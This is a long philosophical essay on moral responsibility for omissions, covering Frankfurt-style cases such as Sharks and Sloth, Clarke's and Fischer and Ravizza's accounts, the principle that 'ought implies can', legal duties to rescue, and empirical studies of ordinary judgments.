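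In 1994, Harry Frankfurt changed one detail of Sharks and got a different result. Clarke's version of this case, *Sloth*, replaces the sharks with someone who is monitoring John's thoughts and would have prevented him from deciding to save the child if he had seriously considered it. John never does, and decides on his own not to bother. The monitor does nothing, and the child drowns. John could not have saved the child, because he could not have formed the intention to. Yet he seems responsible for failing to, since nobody interfered with him and he stayed on the beach only because he was unwilling to help.

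Frankfurt used the same device in 1969 to argue that responsibility for *actions* does not require the ability to do otherwise. In *Hero*, a case of this type, Matthew rescues a drowning child of his own accord. If he had seriously thought of leaving the child, a monitor would have made him carry out the rescue. Matthew seems to deserve praise even though he could not have done otherwise.

The same contrast appears in a pair of cases from Alison McIntyre. In both, a forest ranger decides not to light a backfire that would stop a forest fire. In the first, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet. In the second, the equipment is fine, but a neurologist working for fanatical environmentalists would have stopped the ranger from deciding to use it. The ranger seems responsible for failing to stop the fire only in the second case.

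These pairs are a problem for a simple can clause. John lacks the specific ability to save the child in both Sharks and Sloth, so a clause that requires that ability excuses him in both. If the clause requires only general ability, it excuses him in neither, because the sharks do not take away his ability to swim or to rescue people in safer water.

One response is to keep the strict clause and deny that John is responsible in Sloth. Van Inwagen gives a similar answer about Henry, who has promised to feed a cat but goes to Camp David instead. A neurosurgeon would have reversed any decision by Henry to stay at home, but she never has to intervene. Van Inwagen argues that it would be wrong to advise Henry to stay and feed the cat, since he is unable to, so it is not true that he should have stayed. The argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can".

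This response gives John a better excuse in Sloth than in Sharks, which seems strange because the monitor in Sloth did nothing. The monitor would have prevented John from even deciding to attempt a rescue, so John could not have tried. A strict can clause then excuses him for not trying as well as for not saving the child, and he can be blamed at most for not thinking seriously about a rescue. In Sharks, he is at least to blame for not trying.

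### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza accept both verdicts and try to explain them without requiring the ability to do otherwise. Fischer illustrates this with a car whose steering works normally as long as the driver turns right. Because of a hidden fault, the car would also have gone right if the driver had tried to turn any other way. The driver who turns right has *guidance control*, because the driver steers the car, but lacks *regulative control*, the power to make it go somewhere else. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control.

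People have guidance control of an action if it comes from their own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is the process that produces the behaviour, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it is responsive, we imagine the same process operating in situations where there are good reasons to act differently. The person must recognise such reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern and act on them in at least one of these situations. A monitor who never intervenes is not part of the process, so the test can include situations with no monitor.

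For omissions, Fischer and Ravizza distinguish *simple* ones, which are failures to move one's body in some way, from *complex* ones such as failing to save a child. A simple omission has to pass only the test for actions. A complex omission has two requirements:

1. The way the person actually moves, or keeps still, comes from the person's own moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.
2. The result is sensitive to how the person moves. It would not have come about if the person had moved in a suitable other way and no new *triggering event* had occurred.

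A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to the result, such as a lightning strike that burns down a house. The second requirement is met in Sloth, because the child would have lived if John had swum out, but not in Sharks, where swimming out would not have saved the child. Fischer and Ravizza do not count the sharks' noticing John as a triggering event, since his jump would have caused it.

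Clarke argues that this account gives the wrong results when the sharks' position depends on what John does. In *Penned-In Sharks*, the sharks are in a pen, and a bad man would have released them if anyone had attempted a rescue. Fischer and Ravizza treat the man's opening the gate as a triggering event, so they imagine John swimming out with the gate still closed and conclude that John is responsible for not saving the child. Clarke disagrees, because any attempt would have failed just as it would in *Sharks*. He adds a variant in which an excited shark would have broken through the gate, and sees no reason why it should matter whether the man or a shark opens it. Swenson (2016) similarly argues in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* that if the sharks' noticing John is not a triggering event because his jump would have caused it, the man's noticing him is not one either.

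*Baited Sharks* is the reverse case. The sharks are loose, but a marine biologist has a pen and bait ready. She can't see the child, but if John had gone in, she would have got the sharks out of his way. If we hold fixed that the biologist does nothing, as Fischer and Ravizza do with the bad man, the sharks would have eaten John and he is not responsible, even though trying would have been enough to save the child.

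Clarke's third objection concerns simple omissions. In *Steel Bars*, Clarke imagines that his head itches and he decides not to scratch it, unaware that steel bars around his arm would have stopped him. He is clearly not responsible for not scratching. But the bars play no part in the process that keeps his arm at his side, and without them he would sometimes respond to good reasons by scratching. His omission therefore passes Fischer and Ravizza's test, even though he could not have scratched.

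The philosopher Byrd proposes a repair that holds fixed only the choices of rational agents, so that the bad man's decision counts as a triggering event and the sharks' behaviour does not. Swenson replies with a version of Sloth in which there is no monitor, but an undiscovered phobia of water would have stopped John from deciding to help. It is hard to believe that John is responsible if the idle obstacle is a person but not if it is a phobia.

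### Clarke's condition

Clarke proposes that people are responsible for not doing something only if an intention to do it would have left them able to do it. Where the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so":

$$\text{Resp}(A,\neg\varphi) \rightarrow \big(\text{Intend}(A,\varphi) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \text{Can}(A,\varphi)\big)$$

The condition agrees with Clarke's judgements about all four beach cases:

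| Case | If John had intended to save the child | Responsible for not saving the child? (Fischer and Ravizza) | Responsible for not saving the child? (Clarke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharks | The sharks would have eaten him | No | No |
| Sloth | He would have been able to | Yes | Yes |
| Penned-In Sharks | The man would have released the sharks | Yes | No |
| Baited Sharks | The biologist would have made the water safe | No | Yes |

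In two more cases about scratching, Clarke never wants to scratch, so Sue does nothing. In *Itch*, she is standing behind him and would have grabbed his arm if he had tried to scratch. In *Switch*, she would have tried to stop him from forming the intention to scratch, but would have given up if he had formed it anyway. Clarke thinks that he is responsible for not scratching in *Switch* but not in *Itch*. An obstacle that never comes into play excuses someone if it would have stopped them from acting on the intention, but not if it would only have stopped them from forming it.

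The condition is necessary but not sufficient. For omissions that result from a decision, Clarke suggests three requirements that together give a person enough control to be responsible for not φ-ing:

1. The person is responsible for deciding not to φ.
2. The person had the power to intend to φ.
3. If the person had intended to φ, the person would have been able to.

For Clarke, the second requirement does not excuse John in Sloth, because being about to lose a power is different from having lost it. The monitor would have removed or blocked John's power to intend a rescue, but never did. Similarly, a fragile glass stays fragile until something strikes it, even if a wizard stands ready to toughen it at that moment. If the monitor had already removed John's power, he might be responsible for deciding not to save the child, but not for failing to save the child.

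Clarke makes exceptions to the third requirement. For example, someone who released the sharks the day before so that nobody could rescue a swimmer may still be responsible for not rescuing one. He also allows that responsibility may require certain beliefs as well as control. Storrs-Fox describes a man who has always been a terrible runner and lets a thief get away, unaware that someone has drugged his tea to make him very fast. The man could have caught the thief, but he had good reason to think he couldn't, so he is plausibly not responsible.

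In his 2014 book *Omissions*, Clarke is more cautious, and calls it uncertain whether responsibility for an omission requires the ability to act. In their review of the book, Nelkin and Rickless ask why facts about what would have happened should support judgements of responsibility at all. One answer is that they show whether the person's unwillingness made the difference, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether someone could have helped. In Sloth and Baited Sharks, John would have been able to save the child if he had wanted to, whereas in Sharks the child would have drowned however much he cared.

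### Do actions and omissions differ?

In *Responsibility and Failure*, Fischer defended an asymmetry on which people can be responsible for doing what they could not avoid, but not for failing to do what they could not do. He later gave up this view and held that responsibility for actions and omissions alike requires only guidance control. If Frankfurt is right, Clarke's condition has no counterpart for actions, so it brings back a smaller asymmetry.

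Swenson shows this with a voting case. A man called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones formed the intention to vote for anyone except candidate A, the chip would make him vote for A instead. Jones votes for A of his own accord. Anyone who accepts Frankfurt's argument should say that Jones is responsible for voting for A, even though an intention to do otherwise would have failed. Suppose Jones also knows that by voting for A he is refraining from voting for B. Clarke's condition implies that he is not responsible for refraining, since an intention to vote for B would have failed. Swenson finds it implausible that Jones could be responsible for voting for A but not for refraining from voting for B.

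This is the best argument against the asymmetry, because the same choice settles both matters and Jones has the same knowledge of each. Clarke replies that an omission is usually the absence of an action, so we should not expect it to follow the rules for actions. Swenson answers that this does not explain why absences should need a different kind of control.

McIntyre's explanation of the asymmetry is more helpful. An action exercises an ability, so Matthew's rescue of the child proves that he was able to rescue the child. An omission leaves the ability unexercised, so to find out whether John could have rescued the child when he stayed on the beach, we have to ask what would have happened if he had tried. This is the strongest reason for treating omissions differently, though it doesn't remove the oddity in Jones's case.

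Swenson also has a more general argument, in which he arranges four of the cases in a series:

1. John is not responsible for failing to save the child in Sharks.
2. If he is not responsible in Sharks, he is not responsible in Penned-In Sharks.
3. If he is not responsible in Penned-In Sharks, he is not responsible in Sloth.
4. If he is not responsible in Sloth, the rescuer in Hero is not responsible for saving the child.
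5. So the rescuer in Hero is not responsible for saving the child.

In all four cases, something makes the result inevitable without helping to bring it about. If Black is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility because he does nothing, the sharks should be irrelevant too. Swenson would rather keep the verdict on Sharks and give up the one on Hero, which would mean that responsibility requires alternatives for actions as well. He finds Sharks more realistic, and becomes less sure that Jones is responsible when he considers David Widerker's question of what Jones should have done instead.

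Cyr, in *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, accepts the same links but argues in the opposite direction, from the rescuer's responsibility in Hero to John's responsibility in Sharks. Cyr notes that Florian Cova found people's intuitions about Sharks quite mixed, and suggests why philosophers have been so confident that John is not responsible. In ordinary cases, whatever makes an act impossible also explains why the person does not do it. Robbers who hold a bank customer at gunpoint make it impossible for the customer to press the alarm, and their guns are also why the customer doesn't press it. The sharks, however, have nothing to do with John's decision. If he learned about them later and offered them to the child's parents as an excuse, he would be disingenuous.

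Cyr is right that the sharks do not excuse John's indifference. But they are relevant if the parents want to know whether John could have saved their child. According to Cyr, Swenson has argued elsewhere that John is just as blameworthy with the sharks there as without them, but for fewer things. Cyr doubts that this works, but it fits the usual verdict on Sharks, which is that John is to blame for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save the child.

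Cyr's other main argument concerns determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and rules out the ability to do otherwise, the Principle of Possible Action implies that nobody is responsible for any omission. Someone who accepts Frankfurt's view of actions would then have to say that we can be responsible for what we do but never for what we fail to do. This is a serious objection to a strict can clause, but less clearly to Clarke's condition, which depends only on what the person could have done given the intention.

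Clarke's condition is therefore a reasonable replacement for the simple can clause. It matches the common verdicts on Sharks and Sloth, but it creates an asymmetry that is hard to justify in cases like Jones's.

### Uncertain success

In the beach cases, we know for certain whether a rescue would have worked, but most abilities are less reliable. The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a short putt that he claimed he could have holed in exactly those conditions. Storrs-Fox takes this to show that specific abilities can be *fallible*. Other philosophers reply that Austin had only the general ability to hole such putts.

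Storrs-Fox's examples also show why trying and failing is different from not trying. Adelle has a mild seizure that slightly reduces her control over her movements and causes her to hit Ed with a crowbar. Amelie has a similar seizure that reduces her control equally, but she hits Ed of her own accord. Both had the same fallible ability to avoid hitting him, but only Amelie is responsible. Adelle's excuse is that the seizure caused the blow, not that her control was imperfect. Similarly, someone who tries to prevent an accident and fails through bad luck has an excuse that someone who never tries lacks.

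Ordinary language can hide this difference. "She was unable to stop the machine" may mean that she lacked the ability to stop it, or only that she did not manage to. If she had the ability but failed, only the second reading is true.

### Three operators

Suppose that Kemal, Rosa and Tomas each supervise an automated crane. Each sees the crane lowering a container onto a dock worker, has a duty to stop it, and has time to press the stop button. Each believes that pressing the button would probably help, but doesn't bother to press it. The container injures the worker, and no other action, such as shouting a warning, would have prevented the injury.

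Kemal does not know that his stop button is disconnected, so he is in the same position as John in Sharks. Pressing the button would have done nothing, so the Principle of Possible Action, Clarke's condition and Fischer and Ravizza's account all imply that he is not responsible for the injury. Of the views above, only Cyr's leaves room to hold him responsible for it. But Kemal could have pressed the button and thought that it worked, so he is responsible for not trying. If Swenson is right about John, Kemal may be as blameworthy as an operator whose button was connected. If the button was disconnected because a technician negligently left the wire loose, Sartorio's argument about shared wrongdoing might imply that Kemal and the technician are jointly responsible for the injury.

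Rosa's button is connected, but she never pressed it, and the crane's software would have blocked her override if she had. Her case is like Penned-In Sharks. Fischer and Ravizza's verdict would depend on whether the software's response counts as a triggering event, which seems to be the wrong question. Clarke's condition implies that Rosa is not responsible for the injury, since she would not have stopped the crane even if she had intended to. Like Kemal, she is responsible for not trying.

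It would be different if the software locked the controls during normal running but released them as soon as an operator pressed the button. In a similar case, which Clarke bases on an example of John Locke's, a man stays in a locked room whose door would quickly have been unlocked if he had tried to leave, and he is responsible for staying. Rosa would likewise be responsible for failing to stop the crane, even though the controls were locked when the container fell. To judge her, we need to know both what state the system was in and how it would have responded to her.

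Neither version of Rosa's case depends on the disputed verdict about Sloth. A safety interlock blocks commands but does not stop operators from forming intentions. The strict can clause and Clarke's condition therefore usually give the same result for operators, so the dispute matters less here than in the beach case.

Tomas's intervention had a 40 per cent chance of success, which could mean two things. The brakes may work on 40 per cent of cranes of this type, with nobody knowing which. In that case, his own brake either worked or did not, and an inspection could show whether he was in Kemal's position or could have prevented the injury. Or his brake may have been unreliable in itself, so that nothing about the crane determined beforehand whether it would hold.

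On either interpretation, Tomas is responsible for not trying. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, and a 40 per cent chance of sparing someone an injury is well worth it. He would probably have failed, but that is a poor excuse for not trying.

The injury is harder to assess if the brake itself was unreliable. Storrs-Fox's cases involve only a very small risk of failure, but he allows that a darts player can have a highly fallible ability to hit the bullseye. By that standard, Tomas may have been able to prevent the injury, in which case the can clause does not excuse him. Miranda's stricter reading requires that stopping the crane *would* have prevented the injury, and we can't say that. Tomas's omission raised the probability of injury from 60 to 100 per cent, so he is responsible for denying the worker that chance of escape. To hold him responsible for the injury itself, we would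 have to accept that failing to take a 40 per cent chance of preventing a harm connects someone closely enough to it. None of these accounts includes a threshold for how high the chance must be.

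## What "ought" requires

Kemal, Rosa and Tomas all had the job of watching a crane, so it was clear that they ought to press the stop button. Suppose a visitor to the docks had stood beside a working button and seen the same container coming down. The visitor could have prevented the injury but had no job there. Whether the visitor ought to have pressed the button depends on where duties to act come from.

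### Six people at a swimming pool

Suppose a toddler falls into a hotel pool and drowns. Six adults could have prevented the death, and each had a different reason to do so.

The lifeguard has an *entrusted role*, like Aquinas's helmsman. The role ends with the shift, after which the lifeguard is in the same position as any other good swimmer at the pool. A neighbour on holiday with the family has made a *promise* to watch the child until three o'clock. The mother relied on this promise when she went upstairs, and if she comes back early and takes over, she releases the neighbour from it. The father's duty comes from his *special relationship* with the child, though he has made no promise and holds no post. Unlike the lifeguard, he can't resign.

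One of the guests knocked the child into the water while stepping back to take a photograph. This guest has *created the danger*, and ought to go to more trouble than the other guests to get the child out, even if the collision was nobody's fault. The hotel manager is in an office, but has *control over the source of the danger*. Only the manager can have the gate repaired or the pool fenced, so most of the manager's duty is to act before anyone falls in.

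Finally, a stranger is sitting next to a rescue pole. It would be wrong not to hold it out, which suggests a general *duty of easy rescue*. This duty weakens quickly as the burden on the rescuer grows, and it would not require the stranger to swim out into a storm. The visitor to the docks has only this duty, but pressing a button is about as easy as a rescue can be.

Most people seem to accept easy rescue as a moral duty but not as a legal one. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) described a man who is alone in a park when a small girl falls into a pond, and who can swim fast enough to save her. Of the Americans they asked about his moral obligation, 83 per cent answered that he was able and obligated to save her, while 61 per cent of a separate group asked about his legal obligation answered that he was able to but not obligated.

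### Duty and capacity in the law

The 61 per cent were broadly right about American law. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, merely failing to prevent a harm is generally not a crime. The exceptions cover people who have a contract or a close family relationship, who have taken charge of someone, who created the peril or who control the premises. These largely match the people at the pool, though the stranger with the pole is usually not covered. According to the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), when someone has such a duty and is physically able to perform it, failing to act takes the place of the voluntary act that a crime normally requires. The prosecution must still prove that the omission caused the harm and that the defendant had the state of mind the offence requires.

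The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model legislation, adopted its *Model Penal Code* in 1962. Section 2.01 contains both halves of the can-and-ought condition:

- Under subsection (1), guilt requires either a voluntary act or the omission of an act of which the person "is physically capable".
- Under subsection (3), an omission on its own is not enough unless the law defining the offence makes it so, or the law otherwise imposes a duty to perform the act.

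Some American states put both requirements in one sentence. The Arizona Legislature's *Requirements for criminal liability* limits liability for omissions to failures to perform a legal duty "which the person is physically capable of performing", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Voluntary act* (1961) has almost the same wording.

The duty can come from civil law. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-203* gives the example of an owner whose premises had too few fire exits. Civil law already required the owner to keep the premises reasonably safe for customers. When customers died because of the missing exits, a court held the owner guilty of manslaughter because the failure was reckless. Civil courts in common-law countries also start from the rule that a stranger need not rescue anyone, and they recognise similar exceptions. The duties they enforce usually require only reasonable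 care, so the duty itself limits what people must do. A hotel, for example, must keep its pool reasonably safe for guests but need not guarantee that nobody will drown.

German law starts from the duty to act. Under section 13 of the German *Criminal Code* (1998), someone who fails to prevent a harm is liable only if "legally responsible for ensuring that the result does not occur", and only if the omission is equivalent to causing the harm by acting. German lawyers call a person with this responsibility a guarantor. Section 13 does not say how someone becomes a guarantor, but article 11 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) names the law, a contract, a voluntary risk-sharing group (such as a party of climbers) and the creation of a risk. Neither provision mentions the ability to act, though German courts treat it as an unwritten requirement. Germany also has a lesser offence of failing to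 help in an emergency, which applies to strangers.

The American capacity requirement is narrower than the can clause in two ways. First, it concerns the omitted act, not the outcome. Kemal was physically capable of pressing his disconnected button, so his defence would have to be that pressing it would have changed nothing, which is an argument about causation. Second, the word "physically" excludes most failures of the mind. A daydreaming lifeguard is physically capable of diving in. If the charge is negligence, the lifeguard's best defence under the *Model Penal Code* is that failing to notice the danger was not a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take.

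### Is the can clause redundant?

Many philosophers would say that a law requiring both duty and capacity is repeating itself. They accept the principle that "ought" implies "can", usually credited to Kant, which van Inwagen relied on in the case of Henry and the cat:

$$\text{Ought}(A,\varphi,t) \rightarrow \text{Can}(A,\varphi,t)$$

If "ought" implies "can", anyone who meets the ought clause also meets the can clause, so the can clause never excuses anyone whom the ought clause does not already excuse. The pilot whom mutineers have locked below would have no duty to steer while he is locked up, so we would not need the can clause to excuse him.

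One reply is that "duty" can mean either a standing duty or a duty to act on a particular occasion. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, discuss a playground safety worker who sees broken glass and is suddenly paralysed. Removing glass is still part of the worker's job, but it does not follow that the worker is obliged to remove this glass now. Similarly, the locked-up pilot keeps his standing duty to steer the ship but has no duty to steer it on this occasion. If the ought clause refers to standing duties, the can clause is needed to excuse him. Aquinas seems to have meant something like this, since he treats the man who cannot steer and the man without the helm as separate exceptions. The American statutes also make more sense on this reading.

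Another reply separates obligation from blame. Kelly argues in *What is an excuse* that we use different criteria to judge whether an act is wrong and whether the agent is to blame for it. For example, a man who loses his savings in a bank failure still owes his landlord the rent, although we would not blame him for failing to pay it. If people can have obligations they are unable to meet, "ought" does not imply "can", and the tenant avoids blame only because he does not satisfy the can clause.

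The can-and-ought condition therefore does not depend on the principle that "ought" implies "can". The can clause is redundant but harmless if that principle is true, and necessary if it is false. The condition needs only the weaker principle that *blame* implies "can".

### Getting out of a promise by dawdling

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued since 1984 that people would escape their duties too easily if "ought" implied "can". In a version of his argument that he and his colleagues later used in an experiment, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, a thirty-minute drive away. Adams decides he would rather not go and stays at home until 11:45. He can no longer arrive on time, so if "ought" implies "can", he no longer ought to meet Brown at noon. It seems wrong that he could cancel his obligation by staying at home.

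Sinnott-Armstrong holds that "ought" only *conversationally* implies "can". When we tell people what they ought to do, we are usually advising them to do it, which would be pointless if we thought they couldn't. But the suggestion that they can do it is not part of the meaning of "ought", and a speaker can cancel it: "I know you can't get there by noon now, but you ought to."

Defenders of the principle can answer that Adams broke his promise at 11:30, when he could still have left in time. To make this precise, we need to separate the time t at which someone has a duty from the later time t′ at which the act is due:

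$$\text{Ought}_t(A,\varphi \text{ at } t') \rightarrow \text{Can}_t(A,\varphi \text{ at } t')$$

At 11:30, Adams can be at the restaurant at noon and ought to be. At 11:45, neither is true, and he has new duties, such as telephoning Brown. He is still to blame for the missed lunch because of what he did while he had a choice. This answer also explains why he should apologise at noon by saying that he *should have been* there.

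The answer seems successful, because I-told-you-so remarks of this kind do not require an obligation that still holds at 11:45. But it means that we must count Adams's earlier abilities when we apply the can clause, as Storrs-Fox's examples also suggested. How far back we may look is a question about tracing, which bases responsibility for a present failure on earlier conduct.

### What ordinary speakers accept

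Some philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can" because of what the words mean, just as "bachelor" implies "male". Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, point out that this claim is testable. If it were true, competent speakers who know that someone cannot do something should deny that the person ought to do it.

Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, tested this with the story of Adams. In one version he stays at home on purpose, and in the other he leaves on time but his car breaks down. Participants rated their agreement that, at 11:45, it was still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Sixty per cent agreed when he had stayed at home, and 68 per cent disagreed when his car had broken down. In a second experiment, on a blameless failure, participants'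 judgements about what the agent ought to do correlated with their judgements of blame but not of ability.

Buckwalter and Turri found that people ascribe duties even to those who, through no fault of their own, cannot fulfil them. They ran eight experiments with about 40 participants per condition. In the first, Walter promises to collect Brown from the airport but has a serious car accident. Participants chose one of four statements about whether Walter was obligated to collect Brown and whether he was able to, and 80 per cent chose "obligated" but "not physically able". The results were similar in scenarios about people with job duties and about bystanders. Even when no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl, 95 per cent said that the man watching ought to save her.

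Participants judged blame differently from obligation. In the last experiment, 85 per cent of one group said that Walter was obligated but unable, while 97 per cent of another group said he was unable and not blameworthy.

Kurthy and colleagues suspected that people who chose "obligated, but not able" were only summarising the story, in which Walter first acquires an obligation and then loses the ability to fulfil it. They repeated the experiment with 123 participants, varying the wording of the answers. With the original wording, 88 per cent chose "obligated, but not able". With the two clauses reversed, 47.5 per cent did. When the options were "obligated, even if" unable and "not obligated, because" unable, only 5 per cent chose "obligated". In a further study, 23 of 31 people who had given the original answer said they did not mean that Walter was still obligated after the accident.

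They then retested four of the stories, asking whether the person was "still obligated" under the circumstances:

| Story | Duty despite inability, Buckwalter and Turri | Duty despite inability, Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's promise | 80% | 1% |
| Paralysed playground worker | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% |
| Lifeguard who can save only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| Suddenly paralysed bystander | 88% | 27% |

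When Kurthy and colleagues removed the clauses about inability from the playground story, 84 per cent of people still denied the obligation, compared with 88 per cent when the clauses were included. This suggests that the word "because" was not the main reason people denied it. Many of those who affirmed an obligation said that the person should at least *try*, or that the task was still part of the job.

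Interviews support the same conclusion. Eric Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods*, describes a study in which his former student Kyle Thompson asked participants to think aloud about a man who deliberately leaves too late for the cinema. Their ratings again seemed to contradict the principle, but when they explained themselves, almost 90 per cent turned out to accept it, saying for instance that the man should have left by 5:45.

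Turri objects that Thompson tested only one earlier design. He points out that people readily deny that a paralysed bystander has a legal obligation to save a drowning girl, so it is unclear why they would need to reinterpret the question about a moral obligation. But most participants denied the legal obligation even when the bystander could swim, which weakens the comparison. The share who affirmed it was 39 per cent when he could swim and no more than 26 per cent when he was paralysed, so the answers may mainly reflect a belief that the law does not require rescues.

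Turri's own theory, in *How “Ought” Exceeds but Implies “Can”*, is more promising. He proposes that "ought" both describes responsibilities and encourages people to fulfil them, and that only encouragement requires ability. He told 120 participants about Alex, who has promised to deliver a package by 4pm, and whose sister says that he ought to. On a seven-point scale, agreement that she was describing a moral obligation was about the same whether delivery by 4pm was barely possible (4.88) or impossible (5.08). Agreement that she was encouraging him fell from 5.83 to 4.33 when it was impossible.

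The largest study, *“Ought Implies Can,” Framing Effects, and “Empirical Refutations”* by Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, asked 1,070 people about a train passenger who stays seated when someone on crutches boards. Participants tended to agree that the passenger ought to give up the seat even if the passenger was asleep. But different participants, asked whether the sleeping passenger *could* give it up, also tended to agree. The study therefore does not show that people think someone can have a duty they consider that person unable to fulfil.

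These results suggest that people use "ought" both for standing duties and for duties in force, depending on how a question is worded. They do not settle whether the principle is true, since some of its defenders argue from the nature of reasons and deliberation rather than from ordinary usage. *Against Some Recent Arguments for 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Semler and colleagues, 2019) rejects arguments of this kind by Bart Streumer. The more important finding for the can-and-ought condition is that people on both sides of the dispute about Walter blamed him very little.

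Participants blamed Walter more when the obstacle was psychological. In another version of Buckwalter and Turri's story, depression prevents him from going to the airport. Only 32 per cent agreed that he was "literally unable" to go, compared with 100 per cent in the car accident version, and average blame rose from 1.95 to 4.49 on a seven-point scale. People may therefore be reluctant to excuse someone whose attention has failed.

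### Can an employer assign constant attention?

Duty has limits other than ability. Some philosophers argue that we must help others until giving more would leave us worse off than the people we are helping, but many reject this as too demanding, even for those who could do it. People in some roles owe others more than strangers owe each other. A lifeguard has to enter rough water that a tourist may stay out of, partly because the lifeguard agreed to the job and has the training and equipment for it.

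Suppose the dock company assigns Lena to watch an automated crane for ten hours without a break, and her contract requires her to be ready to stop it at every moment. She can pay attention during any particular minute, but it does not follow that she can pay attention during all 600, just as the lifeguard who could save either of two distant swimmers could not save both. If her chance of a lapse were only one in a thousand each minute, independently of the other minutes, her chance of getting through the shift without one would be 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, and presumably lower if she got tired.

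If "ought" implies "can", the contract cannot require Lena never to lapse in attention, but it can require things she is able to do, such as arriving rested, putting her phone away and asking for relief when she notices that she is tired. If "ought" does not imply "can", she might also have the impossible duty never to lapse, but it would be unfair to blame her merely for failing to be perfect. On either view, she has no excuse for watching a film during the shift.

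By accepting the job, Lena can commit herself to watching carefully, but not to succeeding every time. Similarly, surgeons agree to perform operations that they know will sometimes fail, and they owe the patient careful surgery rather than a cure. Lena's commitment is weaker if the company did not tell her how hard the task was, or if she could not afford to refuse the job.

Assigning her the task also does not remove the company's own duties, because the company created the danger and controls the crane. It can reasonably fulfil part of its duty by hiring someone to watch, but only if that person can do the work. The owner in the Hawaiian commentary could not have made up for the missing fire exits by paying a guard to look out for smoke.

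A fair assignment is therefore one that an ordinary competent person could carry out under the actual conditions of the shift. It includes a working button, permission to use it without being punished for false alarms, and relief. Ships have long divided the day into watches, often of four hours, so that nobody has to steer all night. If the dock company could have arranged something similar and chose not to, it is responsible before Lena is for the minutes when her attention predictably fails.

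## Inattention and inability that are the agent's own fault

Nobody could fairly blame Lena merely for losing concentration at some point in a ten-hour watch, but most lapses of attention happen under much easier conditions. In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas describe a man called Randy who is about to leave for the office when Al calls to say that they are out of bourbon. Randy's usual route goes past a liquor store, so he says he will buy some. On the way, he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and he only realises that he has forgotten the bourbon when he arrives at work. Al blames him, and most people would think that Al has some justification. Parents who forget a child in the back seat of a car make the same kind of mistake, with far worse results.

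The case is puzzling because three plausible claims about it conflict:

1. Randy is to blame for not buying the bourbon.
2. People are to blame only for what they control.
3. Randy did not control this omission, since he never decided to skip the errand and was unaware that he was skipping it.

The can-and-ought condition is hard to apply to Randy because the errand never came to mind. He ought to have bought the bourbon because he had said he would, and he would have been able to buy it if he had intended to, so he seems to meet the condition. (If the shop had sold out, he would be responsible at most for not trying, as Clarke says of a similar case about milk.) Aquinas would ask whether Randy could and should have remembered the errand, but it is not obvious what "could have remembered" means, because people do not remember things by deciding to.

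### Is a knowing fault necessary?

Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy think that people like Randy are rarely to blame. Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, sets out their reasoning with the example of a clinician who gives a patient incompatible blood. The patient's chart and the label on the blood would have shown the mismatch, but the clinician has not looked at them. The argument runs:

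1. The clinician is to blame for the transfusion only if she is to blame for not knowing that it was wrong.
2. People can be directly to blame only for what they do or omit to do, so if she is to blame for her ignorance, it is because of some earlier act or omission that caused it.
3. Nobody is directly to blame for an act or omission without being aware that it is wrong.
4. She must also have been aware that the earlier act or omission risked leaving her ignorant.
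5. So she is to blame for the transfusion only if she knowingly did something wrong beforehand and was aware of that risk.

If the clinician decided to skip a check that she knew she ought to make, and realised what she might miss, she is to blame. If she never thought of the check, we have to look for an earlier fault that she committed knowingly. Such faults are rare, so the sceptics conclude that people blame each other far too often. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Rosen goes further and argues that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame. His reason is that someone who seems to have acted against their own judgement may have talked themselves out of it just beforehand, and it is very hard to tell the difference.

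The most doubtful step is the claim that direct blame requires awareness of wrongdoing. Zimmerman supports a related claim with the case of Sam, who walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer will win a large prize. Sam was able to go in and win, but his wife should not blame him for failing to. Zimmerman thinks this is because Sam was unaware that he was able to win. Clarke's explanation, that Sam had no evidence of the prize, is better. Suppose instead that Sam and his wife had read about the prize that morning, and that the newspaper had described the sign the store would put up when the next customer was due to win. Sam sees the sign but doesn't make the connection. His wife now has a reasonable complaint, even though he is just as unaware as before.

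Zimmerman also has to explain why ignorance differs from other states of mind, since people can be to blame for acting in anger even if they are not to blame for being angry. He answers that an angry person can know that an act is wrong, whereas someone who acts from ignorance of its wrongness cannot. Clarke accepts this difference but denies that it shows that blame requires awareness. On his view, we blame the clinician for a harmful act, not for expressing ignorance, and her ignorance does not excuse her because she should have known better.

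Requiring a knowing fault also excuses too much thoughtlessness. Under that requirement, a clinician who worries about skipping the check and then skips it is to blame, but one who has never thought about checks is not. Zimmerman later said that he had meant his argument to cover only the kind of blameworthiness that supposedly justifies punishment. That narrower argument is easier to accept, since it would be harsh to punish someone for a lapse of memory, but Al isn't proposing to punish Randy.

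### What forgetting reveals about a person

Other philosophers reject the claim that blame requires control. On *quality-of-will* views, people are to blame for conduct that expresses ill will, indifference or too little concern for others. Angela Smith gives the example of someone who forgets a close friend's birthday. She argues that the birthday would probably have come to mind if this person really valued the friendship, so the friend can reasonably ask for an explanation.

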